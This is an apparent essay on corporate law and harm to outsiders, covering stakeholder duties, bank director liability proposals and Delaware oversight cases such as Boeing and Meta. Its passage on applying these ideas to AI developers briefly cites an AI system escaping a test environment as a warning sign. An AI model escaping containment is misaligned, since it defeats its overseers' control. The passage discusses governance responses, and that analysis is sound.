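Kent Greenfield, a law professor, would build the interests of workers and other groups directly into corporate law, through directors' duties and board membership. Glynn (2008), in *Communities and Their Corporations*, finds his case persuasive but thinks the way American states make corporate law would defeat the reforms. A company's managers effectively choose its state of incorporation, and that state's law governs the relations among directors, officers and shareholders wherever the company operates. States that want to attract incorporations therefore write law that managers like. Glynn would give the power to make this law to the states where a company has substantial operations.

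Putting workers on boards would not necessarily protect neighbours. A worker-director at DuPont might well have voted to keep using PFOA to save jobs. A representative of the surrounding towns would have had more reason to object, but it is unclear who would choose that representative or how one vote would prevail against the rest of the board.

Bruner wants to change the incentives that make it profitable for companies to push costs onto others. The obvious target is limited liability, under which shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. They therefore receive all the gains from a dangerous business but bear only part of the losses. Bruner proposes making shareholders liable in limited, targeted ways. He is less hopeful about disclosure requirements, which he thinks reformers too often accept as a substitute for reform.

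Some defenders of shareholder value also support shareholder liability. Hansmann and Kraakman argued in 1991 that when a company cannot pay for all the injuries it causes, its shareholders should pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. This fits their later article, because a corporate law devoted to shareholders is easier to defend if shareholders cannot avoid paying for the damage.

Limited liability is also less fixed than textbooks suggest, according to Pargendler. New York has long made a company's ten largest shareholders liable for unpaid wages. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the BP subsidiary responsible argued that it had limited ability to pay a civil penalty. The US government answered that the wealth of the wider BP group mattered, and the $20.8 billion settlement came with guarantees from parent companies. But BP was famous and faced an angry public. A small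 firm with anonymous owners would face much less pressure to pay, and collecting from thousands of shareholders who trade every day would be difficult.

### Whether directors would use the power

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) tell people who want to protect outsiders that widening directors' duties would not do so. Under "enlightened shareholder value", directors consider other groups because doing so benefits shareholders in the long run. Bebchuk and Tallarita regard this as equivalent to shareholder primacy. Only a "pluralistic" duty, which gives other groups' welfare independent weight, could lead a board to protect outsiders at shareholders' expense.

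They argue that boards' incentives would keep them from doing so. Directors and chief executives hold shares or receive pay that rises with the share price. Only shareholders elect the board, and a leader who sacrifices returns risks a takeover and becomes less attractive to future employers. The point about pay is consistent with the personal liability calculation, in which directors with more shares were less willing to buy a precaution that mostly benefited strangers. Their evidence from company sales also supports the argument, since leaders seldom bargained for other groups even when state law allowed it.

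An example from Pargendler suggests why. When the British firm BTR tried to buy Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer, Norton's managers persuaded the state to pass a law that made hostile takeovers harder, amid talk of a second British invasion. Less than two weeks after it passed, they agreed to sell Norton to a French company for a higher price.

Incentives can change, though. Hill cites the fraudulent accounts scandal at the bank Wells Fargo and similar scandals in Australia as evidence that performance pay can push people into harming the public, so a different form of pay might do the opposite. Bebchuk and Tallarita considered rewriting executive pay and the rules for electing directors, and judged that reforms strong enough to work would be hard to design and very costly. That is a reason to doubt a duty introduced on its own, but a weaker objection to one that comes with other enforcers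 or different voters.

Critics of pluralism also object that no one can enforce a duty owed to everyone. Supporters rarely explain which groups count or how a board should weigh one group's loss against another's gain, so a director can defend almost any decision by naming someone it helped. In 1984, DuPont's executives could have defended keeping PFOA by pointing to jobs at the plant and customers who wanted nonstick pans.

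But the directors could not easily have defended refusing the incinerator. Burning off the emissions would have protected the neighbours and kept the jobs and the pans, at a small cost to shareholders. A court could condemn that refusal without ranking the interests of workers, customers and neighbours. The neighbours had no right to sue, but a legislature can grant that right to people other than shareholders, as South Africa does by letting workers enforce directors' duties. So the objection is strong when a board has to choose between groups, but much weaker when it has refused a cheap precaution.

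Bebchuk and Tallarita share Berle's fear of unaccountable managers, and suspect that many corporate leaders like stakeholder language because it protects them from demanding investors. They were unimpressed when more than 180 members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, signed a commitment in 2019 to serve all stakeholders. Many signed without the board approval that large decisions normally need. Spamann and Jacob Fisher went further, arguing that whether directors' duties point towards shareholders or stakeholders "makes no practical legal difference". If they are right, an open-ended duty would do outsiders little good but would also give managers little new protection.

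### Whether promises weaken the demand for law

Finally, Bebchuk and Tallarita warn that people who expect companies to restrain themselves will press less hard for regulation. If so, a useless duty would do damage. This would happen only if people believed companies' promises of restraint and therefore supported new laws less, and legislatures responded by regulating less.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government rules in all three groups, most of all when every company in the industry took part. The experiments did not test a legal duty on directors, which might reassure people more or less than voluntary programmes do.

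Some advocates hope that companies' promises to behave well will head off regulation. Martin Lipton, a prominent corporate lawyer, argued in 2016 that cooperation between companies and investors was more likely than government intervention to produce effective solutions. It is much harder to show that a particular law failed because of such promises. Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with its large climate subsidies, three years after the Business Roundtable's statement. The European Union, which has long been more open to a broad view of corporate law, also adopted a directive on companies' human rights and environmental conduct. These examples do not settle the matter, since Congress might have passed a carbon tax if business had promised less, and Europeans may simply want more of both broad corporate law and regulation. The warning that promises prevent legislation is plausible,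 and experiments have shown that its middle step works, but it is not an established fact about legislation.

### Going round the legislature

Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, gives a different reason to doubt that corporate governance can replace missing laws. An index fund owns a slice of almost every listed company, so if one company profits by damaging another, the fund loses on the second what it gains on the first. Scholars hoped that such funds would therefore force companies to stop harming one another, and through them the wider economy. Roe notes that the fund's incentive to prevent harm weakens when the losses fall on ordinary citizens instead of on other companies it owns.

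Roe's main argument is political. People turned to investors because they thought government was broken, but "broken" can mean that Congress is too dysfunctional to pass anything, that an organised industry is blocking a law, or that most voters do not want it. A paralysed Congress will leave private reformers alone, but an industry or a majority that has just defeated a law will also fight a private scheme with the same aim. Roe thinks industry and voters were both obstacles on carbon. Oil companies opposed a carbon tax, and so did many people who drive to work. One estimate he cites found that the average American family would pay no more than a hundredth of the social cost of carbon to reduce emissions.

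BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, is his main example. From the late 2010s its chief executive, Larry Fink, wrote to the heads of American companies urging them to deal with climate change and workplace diversity, partly because governments were failing to act. Oil and gas interests, conservative politicians and the press objected. From 2022 several states withdrew money from BlackRock, several threatened to, and some sued. BlackRock then cut back its support for environmental and social proposals.

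The timing supports Roe's account. Investor activism grew during Donald Trump's first term and collapsed under Joe Biden, a more sympathetic president, which is the opposite of what we would expect if presidential politics had been driving events. But the evidence comes mostly from one movement and one very conspicuous company, BlackRock, which had several motives, including winning business from European funds and younger savers. Roe accepts that other social movements have overcome this kind of opposition, and suggests that quieter and more modest aims might have survived.

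His reasoning probably extends to duties on directors, although he does not make that case. A legislature can often pass a vague duty because nobody yet knows what it will require. Opponents may object only when a court uses it to condemn something an industry wants to do, and the legislature can then repeal it. A statute that names the forbidden act is harder to enact because its supporters must overcome that opposition first, but by the time it passes, they have already beaten their opponents once.

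### The public side effects of ordinary corporate law

Pargendler accepts much of the scepticism about managers' benevolence but rejects the conclusion that corporate law can never help outsiders. She thinks people reach that conclusion because they look only at directors' duties and at how far managers may depart from profit. Ordinary rules that protect shareholders also affect everyone else.

Rules that protect investors can also protect the public. When a disaster lowers a company's share price, shareholders often sue, claiming the company misled them about the risk. They sue to recover their own losses, but the prospect of paying them raises the company's expected penalty for causing a disaster. Disclosure rules written for investors also inform journalists and regulators. Some rules had public purposes from the start. For example, Pargendler traces the first requirement for independent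 directors on audit committees to the corruption scandals of the Watergate era.

If this is right, weakening shareholder protection harms the public as well as shareholders. By one estimate, recent Delaware legislation reduced the market price of companies incorporated there by 1.4%, but that figure leaves out any harm to the public from weaker checks on managers. Pargendler's essay identifies effects that economists have neglected but does not show how large they are. Shareholder suits are also an erratic protection for outsiders, because they depend on a fall in the share price.

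### Whether the two tools compete

The best case for relying on statutes is first that they work even on directors who do not care about harm to outsiders. A clear rule with a large enough fine can work without changing who elects the board or what it believes, and it binds private companies as well as listed ones. This matters because, as Roe notes, harmful business that a public company gives up can move to a private firm or another country. Political effort is also limited, and a campaign that takes five years to win a duty to "consider" the community cannot use that time to seek an emission limit.

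The best case for directors' duties is that somebody has to decide what to do before the regulator knows there is a problem. No statute could have set a limit for PFOA in the tap water while only DuPont knew it was there, but a director with a duty to the neighbours would have had a reason to ask about it. *Competing Visions of the Corporation and Fiduciary Obligation* (Hill and Kourabas, 2026) similarly describes fiduciary law as a flexible way of holding people to account for power over others that no contract could spell out in advance. The weakness of this argument is that the director also needs a reason to act on the answer.

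Specific regulation and open-ended director duties need not conflict in practice. For instance, a duty to report dangers to a regulator would give it information from directors that it could use to apply a statute. The two compete mainly in politics, when companies or legislators offer the vague duty in place of the specific law.

The division of labour itself depends partly on corporate law. Friedman's executive has to obey the law, but breaking it will sometimes be more profitable. The oversight duty helps enforce the statutes by requiring directors to set up and heed a system for detecting serious legal and safety risks. According to work by William Moon that Pargendler cites, Nevada and the Cayman Islands have broadly eliminated the doctrines that let shareholders sue directors who ignore lawbreaking. People who want directors to serve only shareholders, and statutes to protect the public,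 have as much reason to object to that as Dodd would have had.

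## The proposed public duty for directors of large banks

The oversight duty makes directors watch for lawbreaking, but a bank can obey every rule and still take risks that bring down other banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Armour and Gordon proposed letting shareholders sue a bank's directors and officers for careless risk-taking. Schwarcz (2015) went further in *Misalignment* and proposed a duty to the public. Both proposals cover only "systemically important" financial firms, meaning those whose failure could damage the wider economy.

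### How a bank's gamble can hurt its own shareholders

For most companies, Armour and Gordon accept the usual division of labour, in which managers pursue the share price while contracts, civil liability and regulation make the company pay for the harm it does. Contracts and civil liability do little to restrain a large bank, partly because it does the most harm by failing, when it can no longer pay damages. An oil company that causes a spill, by contrast, is often still solvent when its victims sue. If the government rescues the bank, the liability never arises.

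That leaves regulation, which banks weaken when they pursue a higher share price. A bank can reduce the cost of a capital rule by becoming safer, by moving assets into off-balance-sheet entities, or by lobbying. Armour and Gordon expect banks to choose lobbying often, because a regulator may tighten the rule after a bank has invested in safety, while successful lobbying gives the bank some certainty about its costs.

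The more original argument for the duty is that a bank's risk-taking can also harm its own shareholders. Suppose a bank's shares are worth $1 million. The manager owns half, and diversified shareholders own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. The manager can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of wiping out the bank. The expected gain is about $200,000, or $100,000 for each half. But if the bank's failure would also cut the value of all other shares by 10%, the diversified shareholders face a 10% chance of losing $10 million. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so the strategy leaves them $900,000 worse off on average.

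The bank's share price does not reflect this danger. It rises as the bank becomes more dangerous, because anyone who sold the shares would still suffer the market fall and would miss the bank's gains. The figures are invented, but the argument holds for falls much smaller than 10%. In this example, a 1% fall would cancel the diversified shareholders' gain.

William Allen's defence of the business judgment rule assumed that investors can absorb one company's failure by diversifying. Diversification does not protect them from a loss that hits everything they own. At a systemically important bank, the rule therefore protects managers who take more risk than diversified shareholders want. Share options encourage that risk-taking further, because managers gain if the bank succeeds and lose nothing on the options if it fails. Armour and Gordon cite studies that fit this account. Banks with a controlling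 shareholder took more risk before the crisis, and banks whose chief executives had stronger incentives to raise the share price lost more in it. This does not prove that the incentives caused the losses, because banks that wanted to take risks may have chosen such pay.

Diversified shareholders are also an imperfect stand-in for the public. Their losses do not include those of someone who owns no shares and loses her job. The ten US banks at the centre of the crisis were worth about $1.2 trillion at their peaks, whereas economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whom Schwarcz cites, put the cost of the crisis to the country above $15.5 trillion. Armour and Gordon's argument requires only that the two groups' interests point in the same direction, but it also depends on courts treating shareholders as owners of a whole portfolio, which a Delaware court has since refused to do.

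### Suing over losses the bank survives

Armour and Gordon would treat officers' appetite for risk as a conflict of interest, because officers' pay follows the share price. Officers would have to disclose serious risks to an independent risk committee of the board. If they hid a serious risk, or the committee reviewed the strategy carelessly, and the bank then lost money, the officers would have to hand back what they had gained from the strategy. Directors have weaker financial incentives, so they would be liable for ordinary negligence in overseeing risk, with damages based on their earnings.

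Shareholders could bring a derivative suit without waiting for the bank to fail. In 2012, for example, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on the bets of a trader nicknamed the London Whale. Under the proposal, shareholders could have recovered from the bank's leaders by showing that poor risk management contributed to the loss. Allowing suits before a bank fails avoids the bailout problem, but it does not cover gambles that pay off, which may put the whole economy at risk yet leave the bank with no loss to sue over.

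Bank directors have faced this kind of liability before. In 1880 New York's highest court held directors of a savings bank liable for negligence, partly because such a bank was "liable to be wrecked by a breath of suspicion". These claims became less important after federal deposit insurance arrived in 1933. In the 1980s Delaware let companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness. Armour and Gordon found no sign that the state's legislators had thought about banks.

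Armour and Gordon describe liability as both a complement to detailed rules and a substitute for them. If the rules work, banks will rarely suffer losses big enough to prompt a suit. If a bank has found a gap in the rules or lobbied them away, a judge can still ask afterwards whether the board took care. Banks find it harder to design a transaction around a standard than around a numerical limit, and lobbyists find it harder to reach thousands of scattered shareholders than one regulator. The proposal would probably need a federal law, since banks could reincorporate to escape a state one. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of their solution.

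### Weighing public cost against private gain

Because shareholders have no reason to sue over harm to outsiders, Schwarcz would add a "public governance duty" to managers' existing duties to investors. It would forbid them to engage the firm in excessive risk-taking that could cause systemic harm to the public. Managers could weigh public costs informally, as they weigh everything else, or they could follow a formula that would protect them if somebody sued:

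Value to investors = (chance of success × gain) − (chance of failure × loss)

Cost to the public = chance of failure × chance that this failure sinks the firm × harm if the firm sinks

In Schwarcz's example, a project has an 80% chance of earning $50 million and a 20% chance of losing $20 million, so it is worth $36 million to investors. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the firm fails too, which would cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is therefore $10 million, and the project can go ahead. If the firm's failure would cost the public $1.5 billion, the expected cost would be $30 million. That is still less than $36 million, but Schwarcz wants a margin of safety, so managers who approved the project might be in breach.

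The government would supply the figure for public harm. In the final version of *Misalignment* (2016), Schwarcz suggests using the estimated cost of a bailout or the losses of the firm's immediate trading partners. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted, analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that its failure would cost its larger bank creditors $500–700 million each. Schwarcz rejects using the cost of a whole financial crisis because one firm's failure is unlikely to be its sole cause. If the formula used a crisis cost of $15.5 trillion, the public cost in the example would be $310 billion, and no board could approve the project. The smaller figures make the duty workable, but they may leave out much of the harm that justified it.

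Managers would supply the other figures. In the $1.5 billion version, a manager who put the chance of sinking the firm at 2% instead of 10% would cut the calculated public cost from $30 million to $6 million, and the project would pass easily. Schwarcz would rely partly on insiders to expose such manipulation, by protecting whistleblowers and perhaps paying them. The government could sue, and so could private citizens acting in its name, who would keep a share of any money recovered. US law already allows private suits of this kind over fraud against the government.

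Managers would keep most of their present protection. Those with a conflict of interest from their pay or shareholdings would lose the protection of the business judgment rule only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they did not take even slight care in assessing harm to the public. Following a reasonable procedure would be enough to keep that protection. Insurers might refuse to cover an open-ended liability, so Schwarcz suggests in *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest* capping claims and making managers pay part of the sum themselves.

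| | Armour and Gordon | Schwarcz |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Shareholders, on the firm's behalf | The government, or citizens in its name |
| What starts a claim | A large loss to the firm | Excessive risk that could harm the public |
| Degree of fault | Negligence by directors; undisclosed or badly reviewed risks for officers | Gross negligence, if the manager has a conflict |
| What managers pay | Officers' gains; a sum based on directors' earnings | A capped sum |
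| Insurance | None for the part based on earnings | Available, but managers pay a share |

The appendix to *Misalignment* contains a model Public Governance Duty Act, with sections on the duty, liability and enforcement, defences and insurance, and whistleblowing. In the 2015 draft, Schwarcz said the statutory language could specify by how much private value must exceed public cost. Specifying this margin would turn much of an open-ended duty into a rule.

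### Can courts, managers and corporate law cope?

Neither proposal asks a court to measure the harm a bank's failure does to millions of people, which critics could object is impossible. Armour and Gordon base payments on earnings and gains, and Schwarcz leaves the estimate to the government. Judges would still have to decide whether a risk was unreasonable after it had gone wrong. Armour and Gordon concede that judges know less than regulators about systemic risk, but they consider hindsight useful here because what looked reasonable to insiders is a poor guide if the whole industry is too lax. That is a fair answer when the industry is reckless, but it does little to reassure a careful director whose bank was unlucky.

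Good managers might also refuse to serve. Schwarcz takes this seriously and cites 2014 reports that HSBC directors were threatening to quit over British plans for criminal penalties. A threat made while officials are still settling the rules is weak evidence that people will leave. Executives also have a strong financial reason to stay. Those at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out a net $1 billion over the eight years before the two firms collapsed, according to research that Armour and Gordon cite. Outside directors earn much less and are more likely to leave.

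Omarova (2017), in *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability*, makes the deeper objection that American corporate law's ideas about a company's purpose and whom its directors serve leave too little room for the interests of society as a whole. They can accommodate the public only where shareholders benefit too, as when a bank curbs excessive pay. Schwarcz replies to this kind of objection that the law already limits private contracts that harm third parties. That makes his proposed duty coherent, but it gives directors elected by shareholders no reason to care about the duty.

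Omarova would instead give the federal government a "golden share" in each systemically important bank. The government's representative would sit on the board, normally in a passive role, and would gain management powers if specified warning signs appeared. She calls the idea a thought experiment.

Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020), in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, would change shareholders' incentives. For roughly 75 years, American bank shareholders faced "double liability", under which they could lose more than they had invested. The modern version would set the extra amount in advance and make it larger for banks more central to the financial network. Shareholders would pay if the authorities wound the bank up or bailed it out. Including bailouts addresses the concern that a rescue would cancel the liability. Romano and colleagues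 claim only that their rule would offset the incentive to take risks that expected bailouts create. They do not expect it to make shareholders bear the whole harm.

### What legislatures adopted

Iceland came closest to a public duty with a statute that, as quoted in *Misalignment*, requires managers of certain financial firms to run them in the interests of shareholders and "the entire economy". The dean of the University of Iceland's law faculty told Schwarcz that the statute clearly constrains managers, but Schwarcz cites no lawsuit under it. He also cites two commentators who read a European Union directive on banks as requiring boards to consider the public interest.

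In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make large banking groups set up board risk committees, and the Fed issued its rules in 2014. Wishnick concluded in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that the regime had done little to turn these committees towards the public interest. It gave them no explicit public purpose, did not link members' pay to safety, and did not hold members to account for reckless failures.

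Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of internal risk limits before the bank collapsed in 2023, which cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. Credit Suisse's American committee allowed lending to a single family's investment office that lost the bank $5.5 billion. Wishnick sees these failures as a reason to revisit the Fed's choices. They are weaker evidence for a public duty, because both banks' shareholders also lost heavily, so directors protecting only shareholders already had good reason to act.

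The Dodd-Frank Act also lets the authorities recover up to two years' pay from negligent executives and directors of a failed systemic firm. Armour and Gordon welcomed this provision but noted in 2014 that it was untested, and they expected governments to avoid the special procedure required to use it.

Britain relied on regulators, who already required executives to take reasonable care. But Armour and Gordon found that the authorities had pursued only one senior banker after the crisis, Peter Cummings of HBOS. The authorities fined him $750,000, about a fifth of what he had earned in a single year. In 2013 Parliament created a criminal offence for bank directors, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

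The Senior Managers Regime followed in March 2016. Each senior manager at a bank needs regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped this before the regime began. The regime specifies who is responsible but leaves open what that person should have done. Regulators enforce it, so enforcement does not depend on shareholders.

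There is little evidence of the regime's effects. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, reviewed the regime in 2020, most firms it surveyed thought behaviour had improved. Penalties have been rare and small. In 2023 the authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a disastrous computer migration. Nobody has shown that British banks take less risk because of the regime, and its effect is hard to isolate because capital requirements rose in the same years.

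### From banks to AI developers

Armour and Gordon thought the case for relaxing the pursuit of shareholder value was weaker in other dangerous industries. If a nuclear plant or an oil well causes a disaster, people with direct injuries can sue, and the disaster bankrupts the company, whereas a bank's failure is itself the cause of the harm. Governments also tend to threaten the company rather than rescue it. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, American officials let BP know that it might lose its drilling licences, and by 2013 BP had recorded $42.7 billion in charges. A frontier developer whose system killed people would be in much the same position as BP, although the harm could still exceed everything it owned. Purely financial harm would be different because victims usually cannot sue for it. Armour and Gordon mention faulty software as a possible cause of such harm outside banking.

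Their account of regulation carries over more easily to AI developers, who know more than regulators about their own systems, change them quickly and can lobby. A disaster big enough to depress the whole stock market would also hurt diversified investors. But if founders or a few large backers control the developer, those investors may have little say.

The trigger for a lawsuit is harder to transfer from banks to AI developers. Careless banks often lose money before they fail, which gives shareholders something to sue over. An AI system's escape from a test environment may cost the developer's shareholders nothing, even if the escape is a clear warning.

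Banks also have capital rules, which require them to fund part of their business with shareholders' money. Romano and colleagues rely on those rules, along with institutional shareholders and developed insurance markets, to make extra shareholder liability practical. Frontier developers have no equivalent requirement to hold money to cover the harm they might cause.

Managers at an AI developer have no history of losses from which to estimate the public cost of a disaster. For a bank, a regulator can base the figure on earlier bailouts, and the bank can study decades of failed loans and trades. Under Schwarcz's formula, managers at an AI developer could approve or reject the same project depending on what they guessed. His proposals to protect whistleblowers and to make managers assess public harm before they act would be easier to apply to AI developers, because neither requires anyone to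 put a price on a disaster that has not happened.

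## What courts and legislatures have done with open-ended duties

Armour and Gordon's case for suing reckless bankers works only if directors owe a duty to shareholders as owners of a whole portfolio. In 2022 James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to recognize such a duty for every Delaware company or, failing that, for those big enough to affect the whole economy. More than half of listed US companies have Delaware charters. If he had won, much of the harm companies do to outsiders would have become a breach of directors' duties without any legislature voting on it.

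### Meta and the shareholder who owns everything

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge (Laster 2024) set out and rejected the theory that directors fail their stockholders if they earn profits that cost the rest of the economy more than the company gains. The theory's premises are that directors owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and that stockholders, as sensible investors, hold diversified portfolios that rise and fall with the economy over time.

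McRitchie also argued that Meta's directors should have to prove that their decisions were fair, and not be protected by the business judgment rule, because their Meta stock put them in conflict with diversified shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares with extra votes, held stock worth about $67.6 billion, and Meta required its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 each.

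His complaint relied on press reports of leaked documents. Internal research had found that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, and staff had warned that a change to Facebook's ranking system made it "an angrier place". In 2021 Meta spent $44 billion buying back its own shares, while the board pointed to $5 billion spent on safety. Courts assume at this stage that the facts alleged in a complaint are true, so Meta won on the law alone.

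Laster read "its stockholders" to mean investors in that one company, considered only as investors in it. No Delaware decision had said so openly, but several depended on that reading. In the 1986 *Revlon* takeover case, the board favoured a bidder who promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had recently issued to its own shareholders. Many of the noteholders probably still owned shares, but the Delaware Supreme Court condemned the directors for protecting their interests as noteholders. That makes it hard to argue that directors must protect shareholders' interests as owners of other companies.

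He also doubted that the theory would serve the public. A fund that owns every company in an industry gains if they all cut output and raise prices, but customers lose. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whose work Laster relied on, call this the "dark side" of managing companies for portfolios.

Laster thought external harm was a serious concern and McRitchie's strongest argument. But he considered state corporate law the wrong tool for it, because a company that dislikes Delaware's law can incorporate in another state. This objection is much weaker against a federal duty, which Armour and Gordon thought their proposal would probably need.

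Directors who want to avoid harming outsiders have a good deal of freedom to do so. According to Laster, they can and should consider effects on society that bear on the company's long-term value, since a company that becomes a pariah will not stay valuable. Founders can also write broader duties into the charter, and he drafted sample clauses. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* argues that he described this freedom too narrowly. Boards already shape their companies to suit diversified shareholders, for instance by avoiding conglomerates, even though diversifying would make each company safer. Delaware courts also tolerate controlling shareholders with outside interests. In a 1971 case, they deferred to the oil company Sinclair when it took nearly all of a subsidiary's profits as dividends to invest elsewhere, because the minority shareholders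 received the same amount per share.

On either reading, a board may spend money on outsiders, but nobody can make it do so. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide whether the board is willing to.

### From trusting employees to watching them

Laster did name one limit, that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. The oversight duty arose because directors of a large company seldom know what its employees are doing.

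In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of an electrical equipment maker for failing to notice that employees were fixing prices, a crime to which the company had pleaded guilty. Delaware's supreme court held that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion, and did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage".

In 1996 William Allen took a stricter view. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it paid doctors to refer patients to it, which federal law forbids when public programmes cover the treatment. Shareholders sued, and Allen approved a settlement that contained some governance changes and no money. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting legal problems to them, partly because federal sentencing guidelines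 had begun to reduce fines for companies with compliance programmes. He also warned that a claim that directors had breached this duty might be the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

The supreme court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and held that directors breach it if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then deliberately ignore it. In both cases they must know that they are not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

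A shareholder must also normally ask the board to bring the claim before suing on the company's behalf, because the claim belongs to the company. To skip that step, she needs specific facts showing that so many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability that the board could not judge her request fairly. She therefore has to produce much of her evidence before she can ask the court to make the company hand over documents.

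### How a statute gives the duty its content

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty look more useful. Listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019) explains that the complaint survived because the board had allegedly set up no system to monitor food safety. The court called food safety "essential and mission critical", as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (2022). Blue Bell replied that it had followed federal food regulations and that inspectors visited regularly. The court held that this did not show whether the directors themselves were paying attention.

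Food law did much of the work in that case.

1. It defined the wrong. Federal law forbids the sale of contaminated food, so nobody had to argue about how much listeria a reasonable ice cream maker would accept.
2. It helped to show which risk the directors had to watch. Blue Bell made only ice cream, and breaking food law could close the business.
3. It created a paper trail. Inspectors and laboratories record what they find, and a court can ask whether those records reached the board.
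4. It took away the defence of business judgment. Directors may decide how much commercial risk to run, but they have no discretion to break the law.
5. It added to the company's loss. Blue Bell later paid a criminal fine of $17.25 million, on top of the cost of the recall. Damages in a derivative suit compensate the company, so without a loss there is little to sue for.

The last step matters most to outsiders, because shareholders have little reason to sue over a profitable harm such as DuPont's. A large statutory fine turns part of the neighbours' injury into a loss to the company, and shareholders can then sue the directors over that loss.

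When no statute applies, the duty requires little of directors. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised update had let hackers into its customers' networks. Zurn quotes that decision for the rule that, without a statutory or regulatory obligation, the board decides how much effort to put into stopping criminals as a matter of business risk. No Delaware court has imposed oversight liability purely for failing to monitor business risk, although the SolarWinds judge did not rule it out in an extreme case.

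In 1984, no regulation limited PFOA in drinking water, so an oversight claim against DuPont's directors over the emissions themselves would probably have failed. But the Toxic Substances Control Act already required companies to report information about substantial risks. Directors who knew about the tap-water results and that requirement, and let the company stay silent, would have been much more vulnerable to a claim.

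The rule against knowing violations can also strengthen a weak penalty. In the worked example, a firm that faced a $1 million fine half the time would not spend $20 million on a precaution. Under Delaware law, a director who knows that a statute requires the precaution and skips it for profit is disloyal, however small the fine. Some economists consider that choice acceptable because they treat a fine as the price of breaking the rule, a view that Laster wrote "gets an F" in Delaware corporate law. But the added pressure is modest if the company's only loss is the fine, and a plaintiff still has to prove what the director knew.

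### Boeing's two lawsuits

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million and a set of reforms. Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, required regular reports to it, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

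In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and not put them back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements at Boeing and its supplier Spirit, and shareholders sued again.

Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the new one in August 2026. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from reports to the board and the committee. Zurn worried that this turned good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Many of the warnings concerned ordinary business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others described possible breaches of the rules unconnected to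 the missing bolts.

The hardest warning to dismiss concerned "stamping", in which workers wrongly certify that they have completed a step. Reports to the board in 2022 and 2023 listed it as part of a high-priority risk. According to the 2023 report, the rate had not fallen since 2021 despite efforts to reduce it. Zurn held that the directors had not acted in bad faith by leaving the problem to management, which was working on it.

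The reforms from the first suit gave the directors their defence in the second. This is reasonable if the duty's purpose is to make boards pay attention, and it gives other boards a reason to copy the reforms. But it is less reassuring to passengers, since directors can satisfy the duty with efforts that do not work. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) concludes that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a significant event. Aviation regulations applied directly to the missing bolts, and the FAA capped Boeing's production within three weeks without having to show any director's state of mind.

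### Exculpation, insurance and Delaware's amendments

Since 1986, Delaware has allowed exculpation clauses, which are charter provisions that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clauses cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. Because *Stone v. Ritter* treated oversight failures as disloyalty, the clauses do not protect directors from liability for them, but plaintiffs have to prove bad faith. Laster noted that Meta's clause would not have protected its directors if McRitchie had been right about whom they served.

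In 2022 the legislature extended exculpation to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring on their own behalf. In a derivative suit, officers can still owe damages for carelessness. A 2023 decision involving McDonald's confirmed that officers have oversight duties too. In practice, an officer's exposure depends largely on whether the directors are willing to sue a colleague or are too compromised to decide.

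Delaware law does not let a company repay its directors for a derivative judgment, because the company would be returning the money it had just recovered. It does let the company buy insurance that covers the judgment. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing only once a court has finally established it, which gives everyone a reason to settle before then. According to press reports, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in the Boeing case. As in the economic example, such cover can cancel the effect of personal liability. An insurer might charge more to cover a badly run board or insist on changes, but the company, not the directors, pays the premium.

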